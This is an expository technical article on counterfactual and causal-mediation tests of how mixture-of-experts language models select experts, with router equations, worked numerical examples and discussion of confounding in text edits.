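# Counterfactual tests of expert selection in mixture-of-experts models

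## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts, and what a counterfactual test is

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each piece of the input, a small component called the router selects a few experts to run. Developers use this design because it takes little computation for the model's size. The language model gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses about 3.6 billion at a time, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models also use this design.

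Anyone with access to a model's weights can record which experts the router selects and look for patterns. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found that the experts in their open model specialise by subject area and vocabulary. But these records don't show which property of the text led to the selection, or whether the output would have been different with other experts. A counterfactual test investigates both questions. The researcher runs the model, changes one thing (a word, an internal quantity, or the selection itself), runs the model again, and compares the two runs.

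### One layer, step by step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of numbers, its hidden state. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write layer $l$ of an ordinary language model as

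$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

Here $a^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^l$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

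In a mixture-of-experts layer, $N$ experts take the place of the single feed-forward network. Each expert is usually a feed-forward network itself. Let $x$ be the hidden state of one token as it enters the layer. The computation has four steps:

1. The router gives every expert a score with a single linear map, $s = W_r x + b$. Some models leave out the bias $b$.
2. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, $S = \mathrm{TopK}(s, k)$. This is top-k routing, and $S$ is the expert set for that token at that layer.
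3. It turns the scores of the selected experts into weights that sum to one, $g_i = \exp(s_i) / \sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)$.
4. The selected experts process $x$, and the layer outputs the weighted sum $y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x)$.

The layer then adds $y$ to the residual stream. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) gives the same sequence for gpt-oss-20b, except that a normalisation rescales the hidden state before the router scores it. A hidden state in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 numbers and each layer has 32 experts, so $W_r$ holds only 92,160 weights. Because attention has already acted on the hidden state, the scores can depend on the whole preceding text as well as on the current token.

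Step 2 is the odd one out. The other steps respond smoothly to a small change in $x$, whereas the expert set stays exactly the same until some unselected expert overtakes a selected one, and then it changes all at once. That change is an expert switch. The distance to the nearest switch is the router margin, the gap between the weakest selected score and the strongest unselected one:

$$\min_{i \in S} s_i - \max_{j \notin S} s_j$$

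Suppose an intervention, meaning any deliberate change to the input or to an internal quantity, adds a vector $\delta$ to the router's input. Each score moves by $w_i \cdot \delta$, where $w_i$ is expert $i$'s row of $W_r$. The set changes if, for some selected expert $i$ and some unselected expert $j$,

$$(w_j - w_i) \cdot \delta > s_i - s_j$$

So raising every expert's score by the same amount doesn't change which experts the model selects, however large the increase. A small change along the difference between two experts' rows can change the selection.

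Suppose four experts have scores 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, and $k = 2$. The router selects the first two, with weights 0.62 and 0.38, and the margin between the second and third scores is 0.1. If an intervention raises the third score by 0.05, the selection and weights stay the same. If it raises that score by 0.2, the third expert replaces the second, and the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. The second expert's weight falls from 0.38 to zero even though its own score has not changed.

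Models differ in step 3. OLMoE applies the softmax to the scores of all 64 experts and uses the resulting probabilities as weights, so the weights of the selected experts sum to less than one. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) describes both conventions and uses the second. In the four-expert example, without renormalisation, the harmless increase of 0.05 in the third score lowers the first expert's weight from 0.453 to 0.448 and the second's from 0.275 to 0.272, so the output changes slightly even though no expert has switched. A paper's equations may not settle which convention a model follows. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives only the renormalised formula for the four models it studies, including OLMoE.

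Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. Their output is added to the weighted sum. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model used in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), routes each token to 8 of 256 experts and also sends it through 1 shared expert. The shared expert still runs when the routed experts are switched, so a switch may change the output less than it would in a model without shared experts.

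### Load balancing

Left to itself, training tends to produce a router that sends nearly everything to a few experts, while the others see too few tokens to learn anything useful. Developers prevent this with an extra term in the training objective. *Sticky Routing* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, p_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of all selections in a batch that went to expert $i$, and $p_i$ is the average probability the router gave it. With perfectly even use both equal $1/N$, and the sum comes to 1. If $k = 1$ and every token goes to one expert with near certainty, it comes to about $N$. OLMoE's developers gave the term a weight of 0.01 against the main objective of predicting text.

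The choice of batch for the averages also matters. A developer can compute $f_i$ separately on each device or pool it across devices. With pooling, the text on one device, such as a long stretch of code, can use a few experts heavily as long as the total load is even. The Qwen3 models use pooling to encourage specialisation, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Function Over Form* (2026) describes another method, which drops the extra term and adjusts a bias for each expert during training, according to how far the expert's load is from an even share. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that this method gave better performance and balance than the extra term in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The bias affects how experts are ranked, so a researcher has to include it when computing the router margin for a model trained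 this way.

All of these methods act on averages over many tokens. As Yoon and colleagues point out, none of them compares the selected experts with the alternatives for a particular token. The trained router is therefore a compromise between predicting text and spreading the load across experts, and its selection of an expert is weak evidence that that expert was needed for the token.

### The models in the studies

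Most counterfactual studies use open-weight models, because the researcher needs to read and overwrite internal values. Yoon and colleagues list the configurations of four of the models below, and *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) adds Qwen1.5-MoE. The last column gives the number of different expert sets a router could select for one token at one layer.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Possible expert sets |
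|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0 | 35,960 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 1 | 487,635 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | about 75 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | about 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | about 1.4 trillion |

Newer models have stayed in this range or gone above it. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts, and Gemma 4, which selects 8 of 128. A researcher could try every possible set of experts at one layer for one token in Mixtral, but this is impractical in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also selects a set at each of its 48 layers. Any study that looks for better or different sets in such a model therefore has to sample them.

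### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Information from one level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one. Much of the disagreement about what routing studies prove is about which level a claim belongs to.

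Association concerns what goes together in the data, written $P(y \mid x)$. In routing, for example, counting is enough to find how often an expert runs on tokens from Python code compared with tokens from news articles. If the expert runs far more often on code, the cause could be the indentation, the brackets, the English keywords or something else in the code.

Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a variable, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. A researcher might replace "must" with "may" in a thousand prompts and count how often the expert set at layer 10 changes. Removing an expert's output and measuring the average loss of accuracy, a form of ablation, is also an intervention. Engmann and colleagues tested whether four first-level statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete, such as how often each expert runs, predict the damage from ablating an expert at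 particular tokens. Across three models and 60 combinations of statistic and layer, none did so reliably. They sampled 200 token positions for each combination, so they could have missed small effects, but a strong link between frequent use and importance would probably have shown up.

Counterfactual questions concern one case that has already happened. Pearl writes $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ for the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $x$, given that $x'$ actually occurred and $y'$ followed. For example, suppose the prompt was "The Eiffel Tower is in", the router in one layer selected a certain set of experts at the last token, and the model put most of its probability on "Paris". Would it still have done so with a different set at that layer? Yoon and colleagues investigate questions of this kind by holding the text and weights fixed, substituting other sets of the same size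 at one token and one layer, and running the rest of the network forward.

### Running the same input again

In most sciences, third-level questions cannot be answered for an individual. A patient who took a drug cannot also be observed without it, and Pearl notes that even a controlled experiment cannot be repeated on the treated subjects as if they had not been treated. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. They work around it by comparing groups, which gives an average effect but not the effect on any one person.

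This problem hardly arises in a trained network, because the researcher can feed in the same tokens with the same weights, change one quantity, and observe both outcomes. If $Y_S(x)$ is the output on input $x$ with expert set $S$, the effect of substituting $S'$ on that input is $Y_{S'}(x) - Y_S(x)$. Both terms can be measured, so no control group is needed. McGrath and colleagues describe the situation as "almost the opposite" of ordinary causal analysis. The equations of the system are fully known, every variable is readable, and interventions are fast. The difficulty is that there are an enormous number of variables, most of which have no obvious meaning.

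The advantage holds only for changes to a finished model. Finding out whether a router would have specialised differently under weaker load balancing requires another training run. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) notes that the missing outcomes for training settings in general are observable in principle, but computing power limits how many can be observed in practice. The tests discussed here keep the weights fixed and need only extra forward passes.

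In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view of what a second run proves. They classify ablation as an intervention, along with activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run into another. Pearl's definition of a counterfactual requires three steps: inferring the background conditions behind the observed case, making the change, and computing the result with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step, because researchers have no structural model that specifies the background conditions. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

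This objection seems to have little force when the question is only which experts run. In a deterministic network, the input and weights determine everything else, and the experimenter has both, so there is nothing left to infer in the first step. The network's own equations serve as the structural model. The objection is much stronger when the experimenter changes a human concept. The question "Would the router have selected other experts if the sentence had been less formal?" has no single answer, because there are many ways to make a sentence less formal and each changes other things as well. Even a clean result for one token applies only to that token. A claim about the model's general behavior needs many inputs and an argument that they are representative.

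Comparing two runs also requires a fixed measure of the output. Language models usually pick each next token at random according to its probability, so two runs can differ even without an intervention. Researchers avoid this by comparing probabilities or logits (the raw scores of possible next tokens) at one position of a fixed text. A common measure is the difference between the logits of two tokens. Xu and colleagues choose the two tokens before the intervention and keep them fixed. Otherwise, a change in which competing token scores highest could be mistaken for an effect of the experts.

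### The two questions

The first question is whether a feature of the input changes the choice of experts. The test compares the outcome, the expert set $S$, before and after an intervention on the feature. The second question is whether the choice of experts changes the output. In that test, the expert set is the cause and the logits are the outcome.

Replacing a word may switch experts at many layers without changing the prediction, if the new experts compute nearly what the old ones did. It may also change the prediction without switching any experts, since the same experts return different results for a different $x$. A researcher who replaces a word and sees both the experts and the prediction change has therefore not yet shown that the switches contributed to the new prediction. To find out, the researcher has to separate the part of the effect that runs through the switches from the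 part that does not.

Having many layers complicates the second question further. Replacing one expert changes the residual stream, and therefore the input to every later router. As Xu and colleagues stress, those routers may then select different experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a substitution at the first layer can change the selections at all 47 later layers. "The effect of the choice" can therefore mean the effect of the substitution with all later selections held fixed, or its effect including the changes it causes in later selections. These two effects can differ in size and even in sign.

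## Separating the effect of switching experts from the direct effect of the input

An edit to the input can change the output by changing which experts are selected and by changing the hidden state they receive. Mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating such effects. In the standard example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable on a path between a cause and its outcome. Mediation analysis divides the drug's total effect into its direct effect and its effect through the aspirin. In routing, the input corresponds to the drug, the expert set to the aspirin, and the model's output to the disease.

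James Robins and Sander Greenland gave the direct part an exact definition in 1992, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) renamed it the natural direct effect and defined a natural indirect effect. In an example where a drug changes how much aspirin a patient takes, aspirin is the mediator. For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, he doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as it would have led him to take. In a neural network, a researcher can read both values of the mediator from two runs.

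Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". The ratio was 3.1% to 22.4%, or 0.14, with "nurse" and 31.5% to 2.4%, or 13.1, with "man". The mediators were single neurons and attention heads. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at the value it takes with "nurse". The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. When the mediator is an expert set, the sum can be far from the total effect.

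### Three effects from four runs

Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ the changed one, and let $S$ and $S'$ be the expert sets that the router selects for them. As before, $Y_S(x)$ is the output on input $x$ with expert set $S$. It can be the output of a single layer or a logit difference at the end of the model. The three effects are:

$$\text{total effect} = Y_{S'}(x') - Y_S(x)$$

$$\text{fixed-routing effect} = Y_S(x') - Y_S(x)$$

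$$\text{switching effect} = Y_{S'}(x') - Y_S(x')$$

The fixed-routing and switching effects add up to the total effect, because the term $Y_S(x')$ cancels. The fixed-routing effect is Pearl's natural direct effect with the expert set as mediator.

The natural indirect effect, $Y_{S'}(x) - Y_S(x)$, is the effect of switching to the new experts while keeping the old input. The switching effect defined here is instead measured at the new input.

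Two of the four outputs, $Y_S(x)$ and $Y_{S'}(x')$, come from ordinary runs. The other two need crossed runs, in which the researcher records the expert set from one run and imposes it on the other. A crossed run can send a hidden state to an expert that the router would not have selected for it. Training gives little reason to trust such outputs because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, the language modelling loss evaluates only the executed route.

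"Fixed routing" can mean fixing only the set of selected experts or also fixing the weights on their outputs. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) explain that a changed context can alter the hidden states that the experts receive, the weights on their outputs, and the expert set itself. In the earlier four-expert example, the selected experts had weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If an edit raises the first score from 2.0 to 2.5, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, but the set stays the same. This shift in weights counts toward the fixed-routing effect if the researcher fixes only the set, and toward the effect of switching experts if the researcher fixes the weights too. Xu and colleagues fix the sets and let the weights change, and the definitions above do the same.

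A researcher can instead route both inputs through the same set of experts, chosen in advance, such as the layer's most frequently used ones. Pearl calls the resulting difference in output a controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant can block the path through the mediator, here the choice of experts, but not the direct path.

### A worked example

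For example, a layer might have two experts, A and B, and use top-1 routing that gives the selected expert a weight of 1. The hidden state has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The router scores are $x_1$ for A and $x_2$ for B. Expert A returns $2x_1$ and expert B returns $3x_2 - x_1$. If $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the router switches from B to A.

| Input | Output with B | Output with A |
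|---|---|---|
| Old, $x_1 = 0.9$ | 2.1 (ordinary run) | 1.8 |
| New, $x_1 = 1.1$ | 1.9 | 2.2 (ordinary run) |

The total effect is 2.2 − 2.1 = +0.1. If B stays selected, the output falls to 1.9, so the fixed-routing effect is 1.9 − 2.1 = −0.2. Estimating the total effect from the derivative at the old input gives the wrong sign. The estimate is also −0.2, because B's output falls by 1 for each unit increase in $x_1$ and $x_1$ increases by 0.2.

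The switching effect is 2.2 − 1.9 = +0.3 at the new input and 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3 at the old input. Both are correct; the sign changes because A does worse than B on the old input but better on the new one.

The two figures show that the switch was necessary for the increase in output but not sufficient. Preventing the switch would have made the output go down instead of up. Forcing the switch without changing the input would also have lowered the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) draws this distinction for activation patching in general. Copying a value into the run that lacks a behavior tests whether the value is sufficient to restore it, and copying a value from that run into the one that has the behavior tests whether the original value was necessary.

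### Why the order matters

The fixed-routing effect and the switching effect at the old input sum to −0.5, far from the total of +0.1. The missing 0.6 is an interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general formula, which in the notation used here is

$$Y_{S'}(x') - Y_{S'}(x) - Y_S(x') + Y_S(x)$$

With the numbers from the table, this is 2.2 − 1.8 − 1.9 + 2.1 = 0.6. The first two terms give A's response to the edit, +0.4, and the last two subtract B's response, −0.2. The interaction is therefore the difference between the new and old experts' responses to the same edit, and it is zero only if those responses are equal.

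An expert set determines which function the layer applies to its input, so the expert set and the input interact by construction. Aspirin, by contrast, might simply add its benefit to the drug's. Having several experts would serve little purpose if they all responded to edits in the same way.

Pearl's Theorem 3 handles the problem by expressing the total effect as the direct effect of going from old to new minus the indirect effect of going from new back to old. In the example, the reverse indirect effect keeps $x_1$ at 1.1 and replaces A with B, which changes the output by −0.3, so the total effect is −0.2 − (−0.3) = +0.1. In a linear system, reversing a transition only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

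There are two correct ways to divide the total effect. Changing the input first gives −0.2 for the input and +0.3 for the experts, while changing the experts first gives −0.3 for the experts and +0.4 for the input. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) explain in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that the choice determines which of the two effects includes the interaction, and that it is often somewhat arbitrary. Averaging over the two orders avoids the choice, but here it would give a switching effect of zero even though the switch reversed the direction of the result.

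Papers use the name "natural indirect effect" for both orders. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the effect at the old input, −0.3 in the example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who gives that name to the effect at the new input and calls Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect. Two papers could run identical experiments and report natural indirect effects of −0.3 and +0.3, so a report on switching effects should state which input the model was running on when the experts changed.

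The discrepancy also matters in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several ordinary language models by both versions of the indirect effect. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They show that the interaction is small when the two inputs are close, which they use to explain why Vig and colleagues saw roughly additive effects in tests that only changed "she" to "he". In the worked example, the experts' slopes differ by 3, so an edit of 0.2 gives an interaction of 0.6. An edit of 0.02 across the same border would give only 0.06, but replacing a word in a prompt is seldom such a small change.

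### How large a change causes a switch

Suppose an edit moves the hidden state a distance $t$ in the direction $v$. With $w_i$ and $w_j$ as before, the score gap between a selected expert $i$ and an unselected expert $j$ closes at a rate of $(w_j - w_i) \cdot v$, and the two experts tie at

$$t = \frac{s_i - s_j}{(w_j - w_i) \cdot v}$$

If the rate is zero or negative, the gap never closes. Among the remaining pairs, the one with the smallest $t$ switches first. In the worked example, the gap is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and raising $x_1$ closes it at a rate of 1, so the switch occurs after $x_1$ rises by 0.1.

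Other directions can be quicker. For a change of a given length, the gap closes fastest when the change points along $w_j - w_i$, so the shortest change that produces a tie has length

$$\frac{s_i - s_j}{\lVert w_j - w_i \rVert}$$

In the example, the router vectors are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Their difference has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the smallest change that makes the scores equal has length $0.1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.071. This change raises $x_1$ by 0.05 and lowers $x_2$ by 0.05, which brings both scores to 0.95. Any further change in that direction switches the expert.

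*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes the minimum of this distance over every pair of a selected and an unselected expert. The pair with the smallest score gap may not have the smallest distance. For example, if two experts' scores differ by 0.10 and the difference between their router vectors has length 0.5, the required change is 0.20. If the gap is 0.15 and the length is 1.5, the required change is only 0.10. The router margin alone is therefore an imperfect guide to how easily an edit can switch experts. In models such as gpt-oss-20b, which normalise the hidden state before routing, these distances apply to the normalised vector.

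Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the expert set stays the same if every score moves by less than half the margin. The limit is half because the weakest selected score can fall while the strongest unselected one rises. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) checks this kind of condition on six model checkpoints. No expert set changed in the 150,095 pairs of original and perturbed runs that met it. Because the condition is proven, this result mainly confirms that the code and its rounding behave as the theory assumes. The expert set can also stay the same when the condition fails. In the worked example, raising $x_1$ by 0.09 moves A's score by almost the whole margin, and the router still selects B.

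If the margin stays above zero along a continuous path, the experts cannot switch on that path, so a stability theorem that assumes a positive margin does not apply when experts change. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) warns against confusing the two cases.

### The jump at a switch

Top-k routing divides the space of hidden states into regions, each with its own expert set. Within a region the layer's output varies smoothly, according to Tran Huu and colleagues, and at the border between two regions it can jump. The size of the jump follows from the routing formula. When experts $i$ and $j$ tie, their scores are equal, so $j$ enters with exactly the weight $g$ that $i$ had, and the other experts keep theirs. The output changes at once by

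$$g \, \bigl(E_j(x) - E_i(x)\bigr)$$

In the worked example, both experts return 2 at the border, where $x_1 = 1$, so the output has a kink there, with its slope changing from −1 to 2, but no jump. The experts agree at the border only because of the numbers chosen. If B returned $3.5x_2 - x_1$ instead, the output would drop from 2.5 to 2 as $x_1$ rose past 1, however small the step.

Tran Huu and colleagues looked for such a jump in a small image classifier with four layers, 32 experts per layer and top-4 routing. They picked an input with a large gap near a border and moved it straight across. The difference in output remained as they made the step smaller. When they used the same weights but phased in experts whose scores came close to the threshold, the difference shrank to zero with the step, so the abrupt selection caused the jump. Because they chose the input for its large gap, the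 experiment shows that jumps exist but not how large they usually are.

For a path on which the routers switch finitely many times, Xu and colleagues write the total change as

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \bigl[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\bigr]$$

Here $f(t)$ is the output at point $t$ along the path, and the sum is over the jumps at the switches $\tau_j$. In the original example, the integral is −0.1 before the border and +0.2 after it, for a total of +0.1, and there is no jump. With the modified expert B, the integral is still +0.1, but the jump of −0.5 brings the total to −0.4. A derivative at the starting point doesn't capture the new slope or the jump, because away from a border a sufficiently small change causes no switch. The derivative is therefore the same whether or not the router is free to choose again.

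The jump and the switching effect are different quantities. At the new input, $x_1$ is 0.1 past the border, and the experts' slopes differ by 3, so A's output minus B's is 0.3 higher than at the border. At the old input, 0.1 before the border, it is 0.3 lower. In the original example the jump is zero, so the two switching effects are +0.3 and −0.3. With the modified expert B the jump is −0.5, so they are −0.2 and −0.8. As the edit shrinks around the border, both approach −0.5, so the order stops mattering in the limit, but the switch still has an effect.

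### Many layers

In a full model, the simplest extension treats all expert sets, at every layer and every token, as one mediator. Running the model on the new input with all the original sets imposed gives the fixed-routing effect, and subtracting it from the total effect gives the switching effect. Every token has to be included because attention carries the result of a switch at one token to later tokens.

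Dividing the switching effect among layers is harder, because a switch at one layer can cause more switches at later ones. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* describes this as a feedback loop and argues against treating it as a "router error" added afterwards.

Suppose the output $y$ of the original example enters a second layer with experts C and D. The second router gives C a score of $y$ and D a constant score of 2.15. C returns $y + 1$ and D returns $y$. On the old input, $y$ is 2.1, the second router selects D, and the final output is 2.1. On the new input, $y$ is 2.2, the second router selects C, and the final output is 3.2. The total effect is +1.1. If the new input is forced through the original experts, B and D, the final output is 1.9, so the fixed-routing effect is −0.2 and the switching effect is +1.3.

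The share of the 1.3 attributed to each layer depends on which router the researcher frees first. Freeing the first layer while holding the second at D raises the output from 1.9 to 2.2, and then freeing the second raises it to 3.2. In this order, 0.3 is attributed to the first layer and 1.0 to the second. In the opposite order, freeing the second layer changes nothing, because with B in the first layer $y$ is only 1.9 and the router selects D anyway. Freeing the first layer then adds the whole 1.3. The second layer's switch accounts for most of the increase, but the second layer would not have switched if the first had not.

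Daniel and colleagues count two ways to divide a total effect when there is one mediator. When there are two, and the earlier can affect the later, they count four paths from cause to outcome and 24 valid divisions. Each further mediator doubles the number of paths, so the 48 routed layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B give $2^{48}$ paths, or about 280 trillion, which is too many for any study to report. Daniel and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, grouping the paths and concentrating on the mediator of most interest.

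Pearl's path-specific effects can precisely isolate one route by giving each function new values along the chosen paths and old values along all others. In a mixture-of-experts model, a researcher could give one router the new hidden state while its experts, and everything else, still receive the old one. The output would then change only because of the switches at that router and their consequences. Such an effect is often impossible to estimate from data on people, but in a network a researcher can compute it by running the model again.

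The combined effect of several interventions has to be measured by running them together, not by adding up their separate effects. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads with values from another prompt, and the logit difference on a name-prediction task fell by 3.68. It fell further when they replaced only the outputs of the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as responsible for the task. Some heads evidently offset the effects of others, and there is no reason to expect sets of experts at different layers to interact more simply.

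### Averages over inputs

Because the effects are defined as differences, the average total effect is still the sum of the average fixed-routing effect and the average switching effect at the new input. For a single layer and token, the switching effect is zero whenever the expert set stays the same, so its average is the share of inputs that change the expert set multiplied by the average effect among those inputs. If the expert set changes for 5% of prompts and the switching effect averages 0.3 among them, the overall average is 0.015. Frequent switches with tiny effects could produce the same figure. So could large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, which is why a study should also report the average absolute effect.

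With later expert sets fixed, Xu and colleagues found average absolute effects more than 90% as large as with free routing. They point out that this ratio does not measure how much of the effect passes through routing. In the worked example, the fixed-routing effect is twice as large as the total effect and has the opposite sign.

A small edit can switch the expert only for inputs close to a border between experts. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) therefore measures how much of the input distribution lies in thin slabs around the borders. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) takes a similar approach to small changes in the router's parameters. It assumes that inputs are not concentrated at the borders, since otherwise a tiny change could switch the expert for a sizeable share of them.

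Rare switches can still affect the average. In the modified example, where the jump is −0.5, suppose $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Raising $x_1$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ moves a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the inputs across the border, and their jumps contribute $-0.25\varepsilon$ to the average effect. Half of the inputs use B, with slope −1, and half use A, with slope 2, so the smooth changes contribute $+0.5\varepsilon$. The true average effect is therefore $+0.25\varepsilon$, but averaging the derivatives gives $+0.5\varepsilon$, twice as much. Making the edit smaller doesn't reduce the relative error, because the share of inputs that switch shrinks at the same rate as the smooth effect.

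## What must hold before a test shows cause and effect

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured cause of both the supposed cause and the outcome, and it is the main worry in observational studies. Suppose a researcher runs a model on many documents and notices that it predicts "shall" more often when expert 12 runs at layer 20. The expert may make that word more likely. But legal text could also cause the router to select expert 12 and, through other parts of the network, make "shall" more likely.

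Statisticians would normally compare cases that match on the confounder, here legal documents that used expert 12 and legal documents that didn't. Matching can only go so far because the router is deterministic. It sends a given hidden state to the same experts every time, so the records never include what other experts would have done with that exact hidden state.

Choosing the experts by hand removes both obstacles, because the type of document no longer affects which experts run and the researcher gets the missing comparison. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes. Only the input comes from outside. Once the researcher fixes the input and the intervention, the equations determine every other value, so there can be no unmeasured common cause. The same reasoning applies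 to edits to the text, because the researcher chooses the edit.

Other assumptions remain, and studies seldom state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of these assumptions in passing. They picked the papers by hand, so the count is not an estimate for the whole field.

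### Edits that change several features at once

Replacing "must" with "may" weakens an obligation, but it also changes how common the word is, and "may" can also name a month. The router could respond to any of these differences. Making a whole sentence more formal introduces far more changes.

Social scientists studied this problem in experiments where people read different texts. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that assigning texts at random identifies the effect of a text as a whole but not the effect of one feature in it. Let $A$ be 1 if a text has the feature of interest and 0 if it doesn't, and let $B$ be some other feature, such as length. If their effects simply add, with sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature is

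$$\alpha + \beta \,\bigl(E[B \mid A=1] - E[B \mid A=0]\bigr)$$

Suppose formality has no effect on whether expert 12 runs at the last token, but each extra token in the prompt raises the chance by 4 percentage points. If the formal versions are five tokens longer on average, the test falsely shows a 20-point effect of formality. Testing more prompts doesn't reduce this error. It disappears only if length has no effect or if both versions have the same average length.

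Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling the edits. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck, Feder and colleagues (2022) built CEBaB, a benchmark that starts from about 2,300 restaurant reviews. Human editors rewrote the reviews to change the sentiment about one aspect at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise. Other workers rated each aspect, so a researcher can check whether an edit meant to make the service worse left the food rating unchanged. The ratings don't measure changes in length or vocabulary. Researchers studying routing can address this by using several rewrites for each change and comparing them with edits of the same length that leave the feature unchanged.

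Word frequency is especially easy to confuse with grammar, since grammatical words such as "the" and "of" are also the most common. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small mixture-of-experts models and compared 15 pairs of grammatical and content words whose frequencies differed by less than a factor of two. The router still separated the two classes at every layer, so frequency alone doesn't explain the separation. This comparison is observational, but a researcher can match replacement words by frequency in the same way.

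Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no method can recover them as separate features, and the researcher needs more varied data. The outcome measure can also combine two different uses of a word. Vig and colleagues used the probability of "they" to measure gender-neutral reference, but could not distinguish the singular "they" from the plural.

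A researcher who searches thousands of internal features for the one that best tracks an expert switch should test that feature on new prompts, because it may partly fit noise in the prompts used to find it. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) warn against using the same data to discover a feature and to estimate its effect, and they recommend splitting the data.

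### Inputs unlike anything in training

Researchers often remove information by replacing a hidden state with zeros, but the zeros can change a router's selection regardless of what information they remove. If $x = 0$, the scores $W_r x + b$ reduce to the biases $b$, and every token goes to the $k$ experts with the largest biases. In a model without biases, all the scores tie at zero and the selection depends on how the code breaks ties. Nearly every expert set would change, and the researcher would learn nothing about the removed information.

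Random noise has a similar problem. It changes an expert's score most, relative to the others, when the expert's router vector is far from the average router vector. Strong noise therefore makes the router select such experts more often, regardless of the text. The selected experts then receive hidden states that they never received in training.

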